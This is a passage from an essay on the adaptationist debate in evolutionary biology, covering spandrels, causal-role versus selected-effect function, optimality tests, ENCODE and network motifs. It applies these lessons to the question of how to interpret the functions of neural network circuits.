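The result could have cast doubt on Barash's story, though it did not prove him wrong about mountain bluebirds, since it came from a different species. Morton and colleagues found a way to keep the story. They suggested that replacement mates were perhaps common among mountain bluebirds and scarce among eastern ones, so that only the mountain males could drive a female away and still find another. They wrote that both studies were consistent with evolutionary theory, as they presumed "any careful study would" be. Gould and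 Lewontin asked what use a theory is if no careful study can count against it. The suggestion about scarce mates could be tested by counting the unpaired females in both populations. Without that count, it only reconciles two results that the researchers already had.

The paper also retells a story from Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who studied fingerprints. The philosopher Herbert Spencer visited Galton's laboratory and heard that nobody knew how the ridges on fingers originated, although anatomists had dissected the fingers of unborn children to find out. Spencer said they should start from the purpose of the ridges and work backwards. He argued at length that the mouths of the sweat glands are delicate, so the ridges on either side must protect them. Galton replied that the argument was beautiful and deserved to be true, but that the glands open along the tops of the ridges,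 not in the valleys between them.

Spencer's explanation was at least definite enough for a single anatomical fact to refute it, which makes it a better hypothesis than one that fits any result. His mistake was to elaborate it before examining a finger. The anatomical fact rules out only the purpose he proposed, and the ridges may have another.

### Five alternatives to direct adaptation

Gould and Lewontin propose five other ways to explain a trait, most of which still involve natural selection somewhere:

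- Chance can establish a trait without selection. In a finite population, the share of individuals that carry a gene variant drifts at random from one generation to the next. Let N be the population size and s the variant's selective advantage. If Ns is large, the worse variant seldom wins by chance, but if Ns is around 1 or less it often does. Even a useful new mutation has a probability of only about 2s of establishing itself, so with an advantage of 1%, about 98 in 100 such mutations are lost.
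- Selection for one trait can change another. When researchers bred mice for body size alone, brain size changed too, roughly as body size raised to the power 0.35. Doubling the size of the body therefore enlarges the brain by about 27%, without any selection for larger brains.
- Selection and good fit can occur separately. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs a female lays will spread even if food is so scarce that no more young survive, which leaves the species no better adapted. Conversely, corals grow into shapes that suit the local current without selection for each shape. Genetically identical members of one colony can take different shapes in different places.
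- Selection can explain why a trait exists but not why it takes one form rather than another. *Cerion* land snails on windy Bahamian coasts have white, thick, squat shells. There are two ways for a shell to develop its whiteness, two for thickness and three for squatness, and all 12 combinations exist. Which one a given island has is probably an accident of history.
- A part that exists for other reasons can acquire a use. Many molluscs have V-shaped ribs, grooves or colour patterns, which the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher attributed to the way the shell grows. They often do nothing, and on some clams they are invisible because the animal lives buried in sediment. But one flattened clam has translucent triangles in its shell that let light in to the algae living underneath.

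The mollusc example depends on a distinction made throughout the paper, between what a part is useful for now and why it exists. Gould and Vrba, in *Exaptation*, note that biologists had been defining adaptation both ways, often without noticing the difference. Feathers, the usual example of a change of use, may first have kept small dinosaurs warm and only later helped birds fly. In a neural network, ablating a part shows only what that part is useful for now, however large the effect.

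The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the distinction in a 1997 exchange with Gould in The New York Review of Books. Most snails have a space around the axis of their shell, and a few species use it to brood their eggs. Pinker argued that natural selection had put the space to use in those species by altering their anatomy and behaviour. He also argued that organs such as eyes have too many precisely arranged parts to be by-products or products of chance.

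Gould agreed that selection is responsible for the later changes. But winding a tube around an axis unavoidably creates the space, and thousands of species have it without brooding eggs in it. Both men were right about the snails, because one was explaining the brooding and the other was explaining the space. On eyes, Gould accepted that selection is the only known cause of complex structures that work well, but denied that every complex structure is an adaptation. Pinker's argument is still useful as a guide, because the more closely many parts fit a demanding task, the less likely they are to all be by-products, though any one of them could be.

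### In defence of asking what a trait is for

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr agreed with much of this. In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), he calls the attack on unsupported explanations "fully justified" and says that nearly all evolutionists have underestimated chance. But he blames careless use of the adaptationist programme rather than the programme itself, which he defends mainly by its results. Asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover that the blood circulates. Mayr thinks that without the habit of asking what organs are for, we probably still wouldn't know what the thymus or the pituitary gland does.

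He also defends trying another hypothesis when one fails, since every science works this way. Biologists who wanted to know how birds navigate investigated the sun, the stars, the earth's magnetism and smell in turn, and nobody accused them of telling stories. This is a good defence when each hypothesis has to pass a test, but if each only has to sound reasonable, researchers can never be shown to be wrong. Those biologists tested each idea before moving on to the next, whereas Morton and colleagues rescued Barash's story with an idea they had not tested.

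Mayr's rule about the order of explanations is harder to defend. He argues that nobody can prove a trait arose by chance, but that a biologist can make selection a probable explanation by showing that it would favour the trait. He concludes that biologists should try explanations based on selection first and turn to chance only if those all fail. But the number of such explanations is unlimited, so a biologist can always try another and never turn to chance. Also, showing that selection would favour a trait today is evidence that the trait is useful now, but it may have arisen for some other reason.

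By-product explanations need not be a last resort either. *Consciousness at sea*, drawing on the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, explains that calling a trait a by-product requires its own evidence, which must show how development links it to a trait that selection favoured. The mouse experiments provide such evidence for brain size.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further than Mayr. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he argues that adaptationist reasoning is "not optional", since even its critics rely on it. One of them, Niles Eldredge, had praised a study of fossil horseshoe crabs as good anatomy to which the idea of adaptation added nothing of substance. The study assumed that the fossil crabs swam on their backs, as living ones do, and inferred from their anatomy that they swam at 15 to 20 centimetres per second. Dennett points out that the study could not have inferred a speed from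 the fossils without also assuming that the crabs swam at the best speed for their shape.

The example shows how useful the assumption can be, but not that biology could never do without it. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, notes that predictions about what biology can never do have a poor record. In 1790 Immanuel Kant declared it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain a blade of grass by natural laws without design, but Darwin published a theory that offered such an explanation less than seventy years later.

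Dennett agrees that some adaptationists are lazy and leave a story untested because it seems too good to be false. But a good story may also be true. The greater honeyguide, an African bird, is said to lead people to wild bees' nests and eat the wax and larvae they leave behind. Researchers found that the Boran honey hunters of Kenya took much longer to find nests without the birds, and that the birds could not have got into 96% of the 186 nests studied without human help. The study confirmed that both sides now benefit, but how the bird's behaviour evolved is a separate question.

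John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker defended a more mathematical approach in 1990. In an optimality model, a biologist specifies the options open to an animal, the benefits and drawbacks of each, and what selection should maximise. The model then predicts a particular behaviour or measurement, which the biologist can check. The aim is to test whether the biologist has understood the drawbacks and constraints. As Godfrey-Smith notes, Maynard Smith always denied that the method requires evolution to produce the best solution. Maynard Smith did accept that the method would be useless if organisms were not well adapted at all.

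This answers much of the 1979 complaint, because a model that predicts a number can be clearly wrong, whereas Barash's story predicted only that aggression would fall. But when a model fails, the biologist still doesn't know which assumption to give up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, those who believe that selection explains most traits then build another model based on selection, while their opponents may take the failure as evidence against selection. Biologists can therefore keep the first habit on Gould and Lewontin's list while using mathematical models, although each new model makes a new prediction that could fail.

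### Are the spandrels really spandrels?

Some critics objected to the architecture. Strictly speaking, a spandrel is the flat space between an arch and the rectangular frame around it, and the curved triangles under a dome are pendentives. Dennett argued that pendentives weren't inevitable, because the builders could have supported the dome on brackets or on squinches, which are small arches across the corners. Steadman, in *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)*, describes how Robert Mark, a historian of structural engineering, corrected both sides. Dennett was wrong because brackets and squinches would have worked only for a much smaller dome. But pendentives aren't leftover space either, because they carry the weight of the dome down to its supports, and heavy masonry behind them stops the dome from pushing the supports outwards.

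Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, replied that he and Lewontin had meant two particular properties, the number of triangles and their rough shape. Any dome on four arches must have four of them, and they must be roughly triangular. This saves the point about the mosaics, since nobody chose four triangles to fit four evangelists. But Gould also concedes that the same masonry can be a by-product in some respects and have a vital function in others. Steadman considers the dispute tangential to the biology, and it doesn't affect the logic of the argument. Still, Gould and Lewontin's example seemed obviously to have no structural function until an engineer showed that it held up the roof.

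Olson (2019), in *Spandrels and trait delimitation*, raises the deeper problem of how to decide what counts as a trait. He credits the original spandrels paper with making biologists investigate how development limits what can evolve, which he calls a major advance. Selection needs variation, so treating something that cannot vary as an adaptation is a serious mistake. But he argues that the metaphor has produced virtually no examples of biological spandrels in forty years, and he denies that architectural constraints exist.

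Gould's snail illustrates this. The space around the axis of the coiled tube looks constrained if it is treated as a separate trait, because it cannot change unless the coil does. But if the coil is the only trait, nothing is constrained, and the space is just a named part of the coil's geometry. Gould and Lewontin had made the same point about the chin, so Olson's argument weakens their metaphor more than their warning about dividing up organisms. Biologists still propose spandrels. *Low internal air space in plants with crassulacean acid metabolism* (2023), for instance, suggests that the tightly packed tissue of plants that take in carbon dioxide at night may be one.

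The same doubt applies to circuits, because a researcher can divide a network into heads, neurons or learned features. If two features always change together because they are parts of one larger unit, a researcher who asks what each is for will produce two stories when there should be one.

### Three kinds of adaptationism

The two sides often argued about different claims because "adaptationism" covers several views. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three. Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is so powerful, and so little constrained, that it alone can explain most of what evolves. Methodological adaptationism is the advice to start by looking for good design. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that apparent design is the central problem of biology and that selection solves it. A person can consistently hold any one of these without the others. Williams, for example, thought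 selection was very powerful but wanted strong evidence before anyone called a trait an adaptation.

Gould and Lewontin attacked the empirical and methodological views. They showed that stories like Barash's cannot establish the empirical view, because biologists could have told such stories whether or not the view was true. They did not show that the view is false, which would require comparing how well selection and other causes predict a large number of traits. Their paper makes no such comparison, and *Splendor and misery of adaptation* fairly describes its argument as "purely qualitative". A list of by-products shows that by-products exist, which few biologists denied, but not how common they are.

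They object that the method encourages bad habits, while Mayr defends it because it has led to discoveries. Both can be true, and neither side compared it with another method on the same problems. The method also does not depend on the empirical claim. If constraints are hard to detect directly, a biologist might begin with the best possible design and look for where the organism falls short of it. This only works if the biologist will accept a shortfall as a finding, which the four habits prevent.

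The critique barely affects explanatory adaptationism. Richard Dawkins can accept that chance explains most genetic change at the molecular level, because he wants to know why organisms seem designed, and chance does not explain that. Godfrey-Smith doubts that biology can settle which questions matter most. Novick argues in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that explanatory adaptationism underlies the other two kinds. Advice to look first for adaptations may be only a modest claim about how to find them, and it is a recommendation for the whole of biology only if adaptations are what biologists should most want to find.

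This also explains why Mayr could call the five alternatives "legitimate forms" of the programme he defended. Selection plays a part in most of them, and that was what mattered to Mayr. Gould and Lewontin wanted to know about the other parts, such as why molluscs keep producing V-shaped patterns that most of them don't use.

Circuit researchers can hold similar views without stating them. A researcher can ask what each head is for as a method, while suspecting that many heads have no particular function. The claim that most heads exist because they do some identifiable job is an empirical one, and no number of appealing circuit diagrams would establish it. Researchers also choose whether to explain only the model's successes or its mistakes as well.

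By-products, constraints and changes of use are now textbook ideas in biology, according to *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that biologists still publish claims that a trait is optimal without naming an alternative, and that they rarely say what result would make them give the claim up.

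## How biologists test what a trait is for

Biologists use "function" to mean both what a part is useful for now and why it exists. Gould and Lewontin wanted to keep these two meanings apart. A claim about current use needs a different test from a claim about why the part exists, and several disputes in biology since 1979 have depended on which test the researchers had run.

### Two meanings of "function"

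The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system. A researcher picks a capacity, such as the body's ability to supply its tissues with oxygen, and works out how the parts together produce it. In that analysis, the heart's function is to pump blood. Philosophers call this a causal-role function, and all the evidence for it comes from how the system works now. The researcher measures what the heart does, interferes with it, and checks how the oxygen supply changes.

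The researcher chooses the capacity, though. The heart also makes a sound, which contributes to a doctor's ability to diagnose a faulty valve. The sound has a causal-role function relative to that capacity, but nobody thinks hearts exist to help doctors.

Larry Wright had offered a stricter definition in 1973, under which a part's function is Z if the part is there because it does Z, and Z results from the part being there. The heart's pumping meets both conditions, because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. The sound of the heart also results from having one, but it isn't the reason we have one. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into the selected-effect function, the effect for which natural selection favoured a part in earlier generations. Evidence for such a function has to be historical, showing that ancestors varied, that their offspring inherited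 the differences, and that this particular effect helped some ancestors to reproduce.

Stopping the heart kills the animal but provides none of that evidence. Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, quote the philosopher Robert Brandon as saying that a trait that appears through a single mutation is not yet an adaptation, however useful it is, and becomes one only if it spreads because it is useful.

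Doolittle and Brunet suggest asking three questions about any stretch of DNA. Does it have a detectable effect? Does that effect now help the organism to survive and reproduce? Did past selection for that contribution put the DNA there? Certain repeated sequences, for example, have a harmful effect because they cause Huntington's disease. Even careful laboratory studies of the effects of missing DNA often don't check whether the change affects survival or reproduction.

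A part can also be vital now even if selection never favoured its spread. Suppose a gene's product happens to neutralise a poison that the cell does not yet make. Later, another gene mutates and starts making the poison. The mutation does no harm, because the antidote is already there, so it may spread by chance. From then on, losing the antidote would harm the cell, so selection preserves it. Doolittle and Brunet call this constructive neutral evolution. They think something similar may have happened with chaperones, proteins that help other proteins fold. Once chaperones existed, less stable proteins could evolve and come to depend on them. An experimenter who deleted a chaperone would see severe damage, but much of it would come from dependencies that arose after the chaperone did.

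### From a possible history to an actual one

In his 1990 book *Adaptation and Environment*, Brandon set out what a complete explanation of an adaptation would contain:

- evidence that selection occurred, with some variants reproducing more than others because they suited their environment better
- an ecological explanation of why they suited it better
- evidence that offspring inherit the trait
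- information about how genes move between groups and how conditions vary from place to place
- evidence from the organism's ancestry about which version of the trait came first.

Grasses on old mine workings come close to meeting all five. The waste contains copper, zinc and lead, which poison most seedlings from nearby pasture, but a few plants tolerate the metals and pass this tolerance to their offspring. On clean soil, ordinary plants tend to outcompete the tolerant ones. Pollen blows between the mine and the pasture, yet the proportion of tolerant plants can change sharply within a few metres, so selection must be strong enough to overcome the mixing. The mines are also younger than the pasture, so tolerance is the newer condition in these populations.

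Few traits have such a convenient history. Brandon calls an explanation "how-possibly" when biologists have to assume some of its conditions. It moves gradually towards a how-actually explanation as they find evidence for those conditions. David Barash's account of jealous bluebirds was a how-possibly explanation, as was the later suggestion that replacement mates were scarce in one species. Such explanations are a useful starting point because researchers can use them to decide what to measure.

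### How closely must an optimality model fit?

Biologists try to do better with optimality models, which predict a number. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, point out that a successful prediction may support any of three claims: that selection played some role in the trait's evolution, that it was an important cause, or that it is enough to explain the trait, which is then the best of the available alternatives.

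Sickle-cell disease shows that selection can be an important cause of how common a trait is without fully explaining it. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have an advantage over people with two copies or none, so predicting how common the gene is requires taking selection into account. But when both parents have one copy, on average only half their children will have one copy too. The rules of inheritance therefore prevent the whole population from having one copy, however strongly selection favours it.

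For the strongest claim, Orzack and Sober require that a model including only selection predict the measurements themselves, within normal sampling error, and not just their general direction. They want researchers to decide in advance what would count as a poor fit. Without such a rule, people can judge the same fit differently. For example, two books described one set of data on wasp sex ratios as a very close match to theory, while a third author saw "a great deal of scatter".

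The result also depends on the choice of statistic. Standard theory predicts that a female parasitic wasp laying eggs alone will produce only daughters, but in many species she nearly always produces some sons. A test that compares expected and observed numbers will reject the model outright, because the expected number of sons is zero. The model might still pass a test of whether predicted and observed sex ratios rise together.

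Orzack and Sober also want measurements of individuals. A female digger wasp, for example, either digs a burrow or enters an existing one, which saves work but may lead to a fight with the owner. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of these decisions will be to dig. The population could match that figure if every female dug 60% of the time, or if 60% of females always dug and the rest never did. Only the first would show that each individual has the best available strategy. A population in New Hampshire passed this test. The observed mix of choices was close to the model's prediction (χ² = 0.608, a difference that chance alone would exceed over 40% of the time), and the females did not differ significantly from one another. But each made only about twelve such decisions in her life, so moderate differences would have been hard to detect. The same model failed for a population in Michigan.

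Another wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, gave a different result. Researchers measured how 12 inbred strains adjusted their sex ratios in three situations. The models mostly got the direction of the changes right but the amounts wrong, and some strains fitted the predictions better than others. Orzack and Sober conclude that selection was an important cause of the behaviour but that the behaviour is not optimal. A researcher who had checked only the direction would have counted this as a success for optimality. Among hundreds of published tests, Orzack and Sober found only these two sets of studies that could distinguish an optimal trait from one that selection had shaped without making it optimal.

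Even a perfect fit does not favor a model over a rival that fits equally well. In one case, a model with selection and a model without it predict exactly the same distribution, so observing that distribution cannot decide between them. Comparisons between models must also account for complexity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a model that adds chance and genetic constraints to selection is more complicated than one with selection alone, so it may fit better only because it overfits.

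Some users of these models don't need to pass such a demanding test. Potochnik argues in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* that biologists seldom claim selection was the only important influence, and often want only to represent its role accurately. This is reasonable as long as they don't later describe the trait as optimal. Work on fig wasps, however, suggests that the test may be too easy. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality*, the usual model predicts the direction of the wasps' sex ratios well but seldom predicts the exact values, and the researchers argue that neither result means much until someone has tested the model's assumptions separately.

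Orzack and Sober hoped that 40 or 50 well-designed studies could settle how often selection alone explains a trait. Zhang argues that such an overall test is virtually impossible because any way of carrying it out would be arbitrary. Orzack and Sober's standard for a single trait doesn't depend on this overall test.

### ENCODE and the meaning of activity

Only about 1.5% of human DNA contains instructions for making proteins. Some of the rest controls when cells use those instructions, but many biologists have long thought most of it is "junk", with no effect on survival or reproduction. The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) project began in 2003 to map the functional parts. In 2012 its researchers announced that 80.4% of the genome was functional.

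The researchers had measured biochemical activity in 147 types of cell, recording where cells copy DNA into RNA (transcription), where proteins attach to the DNA, and where its packaging carries certain chemical marks. Genes and their known control regions show such activity, so the researchers took activity elsewhere as a sign of function. One senior scientist said that almost every letter of the genome had a function of some sort, according to National Geographic's *ENCODE the rough guide to the human genome*, and the project's lead analyst suggested that the remaining 20% might not be junk either.

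Dan Graur and colleagues replied in 2013 with a sarcastic paper that accused ENCODE of a simple logical error: inferring that everything active is a working gene from the fact that working genes are active. They also complained that ENCODE had used the causal-role meaning of function to dismiss an idea about selected effects. By that standard, they wrote, the heart's functions would include making sounds and adding 300 grams to a person's weight. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* later made the same point with the example of a traffic accident, in which the pedestrian would have the function of denting the car.

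In the same year, Ford Doolittle asked what would happen if ENCODE's methods were applied to other species. The lungfish genome is about 36 times the size of ours, while the pufferfish genome is an eighth the size of ours but has roughly as many protein-coding genes. If the methods found many times more "functional" DNA in a lungfish than in a person, biologists would have to conclude either that lungfish need far more instructions or that the methods were detecting something other than function.

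Mutation raises a further objection. Every child is born with roughly 70 new mutations. If the exact sequence of 80% of the genome mattered, more than 50 of them would fall where they could do harm, and damage would build up faster than selection could remove it. Sean Eddy, a genomics researcher who helped plan ENCODE, said in Scientific American's *Friction over Function* that models of this kind imply that at least 85 to 90% of the genome is not critical to health, even if it is chemically active. This argument doesn't rule out uses that depend only on the amount of DNA, such as filling out the cell's nucleus, but ENCODE's researchers did not have those uses in mind.

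### What random DNA does in a cell

Researchers can't tell from these objections how much activity to expect from DNA that does nothing useful. For that they need a null model, a description of what they would see if the claimed function were absent. In *The ENCODE project* (2013) and earlier comments, Eddy proposed building a long stretch of random DNA as a null model, putting it into a cell, and running ENCODE's tests on it. If random DNA showed the same activity, the activity could not be evidence of function.

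The Finch and Pea's *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (2013) describes a small version of this experiment, done soon afterward. Researchers attached each of 1,300 scrambled pieces of DNA to a gene whose output they could measure, and most of the pieces changed that output reproducibly. If the researchers had not made the sequences themselves, they could have reported each of those pieces as a newly discovered control element.

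Larger tests gave less consistent results. *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states* (2024) describes an experiment with a stretch of human DNA built with its letters in reverse order, which keeps the proportions of the four letters but destroys the sites that proteins recognise. Yeast cells transcribed it readily, while mouse cells mostly kept it silent (see Eddy's 2024 commentary, *Mammalian cells repress random DNA that yeast transcribes*). The natural level of noise might therefore be low in mammals, which would make activity there more meaningful.

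But another natural experiment suggested that DNA can be transcribed without having a function. A Japanese group had created human cells that carried 35 million letters of DNA from thale cress, a small plant. Plant DNA should not contain human control sequences, so Brett Adey and Austen Ganley in Auckland used it as a stand-in for random DNA. If transcription were a sign of function, very little of the plant DNA should have been transcribed. Sandwalk's *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025) reports that the non-coding plant DNA had about 80% as many starting points for transcription per thousand letters as human non-coding DNA.

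A third baseline comes from a study, described by Cai (2026) in *“Dark” or “Junk”?*, that used a deep-learning model to estimate how much transcription would start in reversed and shuffled versions of the human genome. *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise* draws the conclusion in its title. That is compatible with the plant experiment's ratio of 100 human starting points to 80 plant ones. If the plant DNA is a fair baseline, a cell would produce about four in five of the starting points in human non-coding DNA anyway. The remaining fifth needs an explanation, but the comparison doesn't identify which starting points belong to it. It also doesn't show that selection caused the excess, because human DNA differs from plant DNA in other ways too.

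Some of ENCODE's researchers had by then greatly weakened their claims. Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014), in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, accept that biochemical signs alone cannot prove function. They note that for the best-measured class of RNA, 70% of the DNA it covers produces less than about one copy per cell. Some noise is expected, because a cell would need a lot of extra machinery to prevent every stray copy. They recommend combining biochemical activity with evidence about what happens when researchers alter the DNA and whether evolution has kept its sequence unchanged across species.

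They were right that these can disagree for good reasons. Among the control regions near the genes for haemoglobin, one is active, boosts its gene in experiments, and has barely changed across mammals. Another boosts its gene but shows almost no conservation. A third fails the experimental test for boosting genes because it helps switch off the fetal form of haemoglobin in adults. It also shows almost no conservation across mammals, partly because only primates control the gene in this way. Critics who relied on conservation alone would have missed two of the three. *The extent of functionality in the human genome* adds that conservation is a relative measure, and that the usual comparison assumes that mobile pieces of DNA, which make up a large part of the genome, are mostly useless.

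Allowing for such problems, Kellis and colleagues cite estimates that 12 to 15% of the genome is under selection, rather than the older estimate of 5%, with perhaps another 4 to 11% in humans or their close relatives. These figures are uncertain, but even their sum is far below 80%. Kellis and colleagues describe their maps as more important than any estimate of the functional share. *Perspectives on ENCODE* now calls the project's nearly one million human control regions "candidate" elements, which fixes most of the original problem.

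### Network motifs

Biologists who study how genes control one another had a similar argument, but they had a null model from the start. In their network diagrams, an arrow from gene X to gene Z means that the protein made from X switches Z on or off. In 2002, Ron Milo and colleagues counted small wiring patterns in such networks. In one pattern, the feed-forward loop, X controls Y, and both X and Y control Z. The network they studied for the bacterium *E. coli* contained 40 of these loops, compared with an average of 7 (standard deviation 3) in randomly rewired networks where each gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing arrows. They called these unusually common patterns network motifs and also found them in other systems, including the nervous system of a small worm. A natural explanation was that selection had favoured the patterns for what they do.

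Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues objected in 2004 that the comparison with randomly rewired networks could not support this conclusion. Neurons connect more often to their neighbours than to distant cells, and random rewiring ignores distance. Artzy-Randrup's team built an artificial network by placing points on a grid and connecting nearby points more often. The network had no function and was not shaped by selection, yet the same test found more feed-forward loops than expected by chance. The original comparison had therefore shown only that the worm's neurons were not wired in that particular random way.

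Milo and colleagues replied that distance alone gives the wrong mixture of patterns. If three neighbours form a triangle and each arrow points either way at random, there are eight possible arrangements. Six are feed-forward loops and two are cycles, in which X controls Y, Y controls Z, and Z controls X. A quarter of the triangles should therefore be cycles, but the worm has relatively few. This is a fair reply to that model, but it doesn't show that selection is responsible, because some other process without selection might produce the right mixture.

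Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde suggested such a process for gene networks in 2006 and called motifs possible spandrels. Genomes grow partly by copying genes, and a new copy starts with the same connections as the original. If a gene that controls two others is copied, the original and the copy both control the same two targets, which is another common motif. Copying and random rewiring can thus fill a network with motifs before any of them is useful. However, Gavin Conant and Andreas Wagner had found in 2003 that most motifs in *E. coli* and yeast did not descend from a few ancestral circuits that were copied whole. That makes independent origins more likely, but it does not rule out the gene-by-gene copying that Solé and Valverde describe.

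Researchers can use simulated evolution to test whether a trait is a by-product. Many biological networks are modular, that is, made up of tightly connected clusters with few links between them. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, asked whether this could be a side effect of saving on connections. They evolved small networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina", selecting some populations for performance alone and others for both performance and low connection costs. Neither group was selected for modularity itself. After 25,000 generations, the networks selected for performance alone scored 0.18 on a standard measure of modularity, while those also selected for low connection costs scored 0.42. These more modular networks separated the left and right halves of the task in 56% of runs, and the others never did.

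Modularity was also useful. When the researchers changed the task, networks that had evolved with a penalty for connections typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. The control populations show that this penalty is enough to produce modularity, although they don't prove that it was the cause in nature. Someone who saw only the finished networks might well conclude instead that modularity had evolved to make adaptation easier.

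### What one loop does in a living cell

Counting motifs cannot show what they do, so Shmoolik Mangan and colleagues examined a single feed-forward loop in *E. coli* in 2003. The loop controls genes for digesting a sugar called arabinose. Theory predicted that if Z needs both X and Y, the loop should respond slowly when X switches on and quickly when it switches off. When X becomes active, Y has to build up to a threshold K before Z can start. If Y is lost at a rate α and would eventually reach a level Y_max, its amount after time t is

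Y(t) = Y_max × (1 − e^(−αt))

and the delay before Z starts is

T = (1/α) × ln[1 / (1 − K/Y_max)]

If the threshold is half the maximum, T is the time it takes for half of Y to disappear. When X switches off, Z stops at once because it needs both X and Y. The loop therefore responds only to lasting signals.

The researchers turned the signal on and off in living bacteria and measured the output. They found a delay when the signal came on but not when it went off, while a simpler system without the loop didn't show this difference. This is good evidence for a causal role, because the theory's prediction could have failed in either direction, but the evidence is only about this loop. In 2005 the same laboratory studied a loop in the system that builds the bacterium's tail, where either X or Y is enough to activate Z, and found the delay when the signal went off instead. In 2006 Piers Ingram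 and colleagues used mathematical models to show that another common motif can behave in many different ways, depending on the strengths of its connections. A wiring diagram therefore doesn't determine a circuit's function, and a demonstration in one loop doesn't explain why the bacterium has 40 of them.

### When removing a gene changes nothing

To find out what a gene does, biologists often disable it in an experiment called a knockout. Many knockouts have no visible effect. About 80% of yeast genes can be disabled, one at a time, and the yeast will still grow in rich laboratory food. In 2008, Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues showed that these genes are not useless by growing the altered yeast under hundreds of other conditions. For 97% of genes, disabling the gene caused a growth problem in at least one condition.

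Some effects are hard to see. In 2007, Nadav Ahituv and colleagues deleted four stretches of mouse DNA that are identical in humans, mice and rats, which suggests very strong selection. The mice were healthy and fertile. In 2018, Diane Dickel and colleagues deleted other stretches of this kind and examined the mice more closely. These mice also survived and bred, but most had abnormal growth or brains. Changes that mice survive in the laboratory might still kill them in the wild.

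In other cases a second gene does the same job, and researchers see an effect only when they disable both. Cells may also respond to the damage by making related genes more active. In 2015, Andrea Rossi and colleagues found that blocking the RNA of a zebrafish gene called *egfl7* caused severe blood vessel defects, but disabling the gene itself with a mutation caused almost none. The blocking chemical did little harm when they injected it into the mutant fish, so poisoning could not explain the defects. Related genes had become more active in the mutants but not in the fish with blocked RNA.

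Later work traced this response to the breakdown of faulty RNA from the mutated gene. When Mohamed El-Brolosy and colleagues (2019) made mutants that produced no such RNA, related genes did not compensate, and for some genes the defects were worse. The effect of losing a gene therefore depended on how the researchers removed it. Self-repair in GPT-2 raises the same difficulty, because a small effect from removing a part is weak evidence that the part normally does little.

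### Necessary, sufficient and still unexplained

Neuroscientists can switch selected neurons on and off, often with light. They call neurons necessary for a behaviour if silencing them stops it, and sufficient if activating them produces it. In 2014, Salil Bidaye and colleagues tested both with a small group of neurons in fruit flies. Activating the neurons made the flies walk backwards, and silencing them made walking backwards difficult.

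Finding that certain neurons are necessary and sufficient for a fly to walk backwards tells researchers where to intervene, and rules out the possibility that the neurons are active only as a consequence of the walking. But it doesn't explain how the fly coordinates six legs in reverse. A car's ignition switch passes similar tests, but turning the key doesn't show how the engine works. Alex Gomez-Marin argued in 2017 that finding a necessary and sufficient circuit isn't enough to explain a behaviour. Researchers also need to describe the behaviour itself and the process that links the circuit's activity to it.

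Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording illustrated the problem in the same year with a computer chip that engineers already understood. In a simulation, they disabled its transistors one at a time while it ran three video games. Some transistors were necessary for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other two games. Calling them *Donkey Kong* transistors would be absurd, because each one only helps with some basic operation that the other games did not need. The experiment measured the effects correctly but did not provide a description of the computation, which would have explained what the transistors were doing in any game.

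*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) applies Gomez-Marin's point to neural networks and uses speech as an example of how to go beyond identifying necessary parts. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits people need to process speech. They understood the individual parts much better after they proposed specific steps in the computation, such as dividing the stream of sound into segments, and looked for activity that could carry them out. Such proposals can be wrong too, but predictions about the order and content of the activity follow from them, and not from a map of necessary parts.

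### Questions for any claim about function

Someone who reads that an attention head "is for" suppressing a name can ask the same questions that biologists learned to ask about genes and wings:

- Is this a claim about what the part does now or about why it exists? If it is about why it exists, what evidence is there from the period when it formed?
- What capacity does the part contribute to, and who chose that capacity? Would another choice have given it another function?
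- How often would a part with no such function give the same result, and is the comparison fair in the respects that matter?
- Does the explanation predict an amount, or only a direction? Did the researchers say beforehand what would count as failure?
- Which rival explanation makes a different prediction, and has anyone checked it?
- If removing the part changes little, could something else have made up for it? If removing it changes a lot, could the rest of the system have come to depend on it later?
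- What does the part contribute step by step, beyond being necessary or sufficient for the outcome?

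## By-products of training, and how to tell them from parts that training built for a use

Claims about how a circuit came to exist need evidence from training. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that people who examine only finished models will struggle to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story. Her example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Europeans believed for centuries that the host bird felt honoured and fed the cuckoo chick out of Christian hospitality. Once naturalists considered how such behaviour evolved, it seemed more likely that the host had been tricked.

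Saphra lists several kinds of structure that can mislead someone who sees only the end of training. Some may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because they were useful early in training but no longer are. Others may be side effects that never had a use, like junk DNA. She advises researchers to repeat their analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. This takes little extra work, and it can show that a structure appeared long before or long after the behaviour it supposedly explains. But she adds that causal claims still need interventions, because observation alone can't establish a cause.

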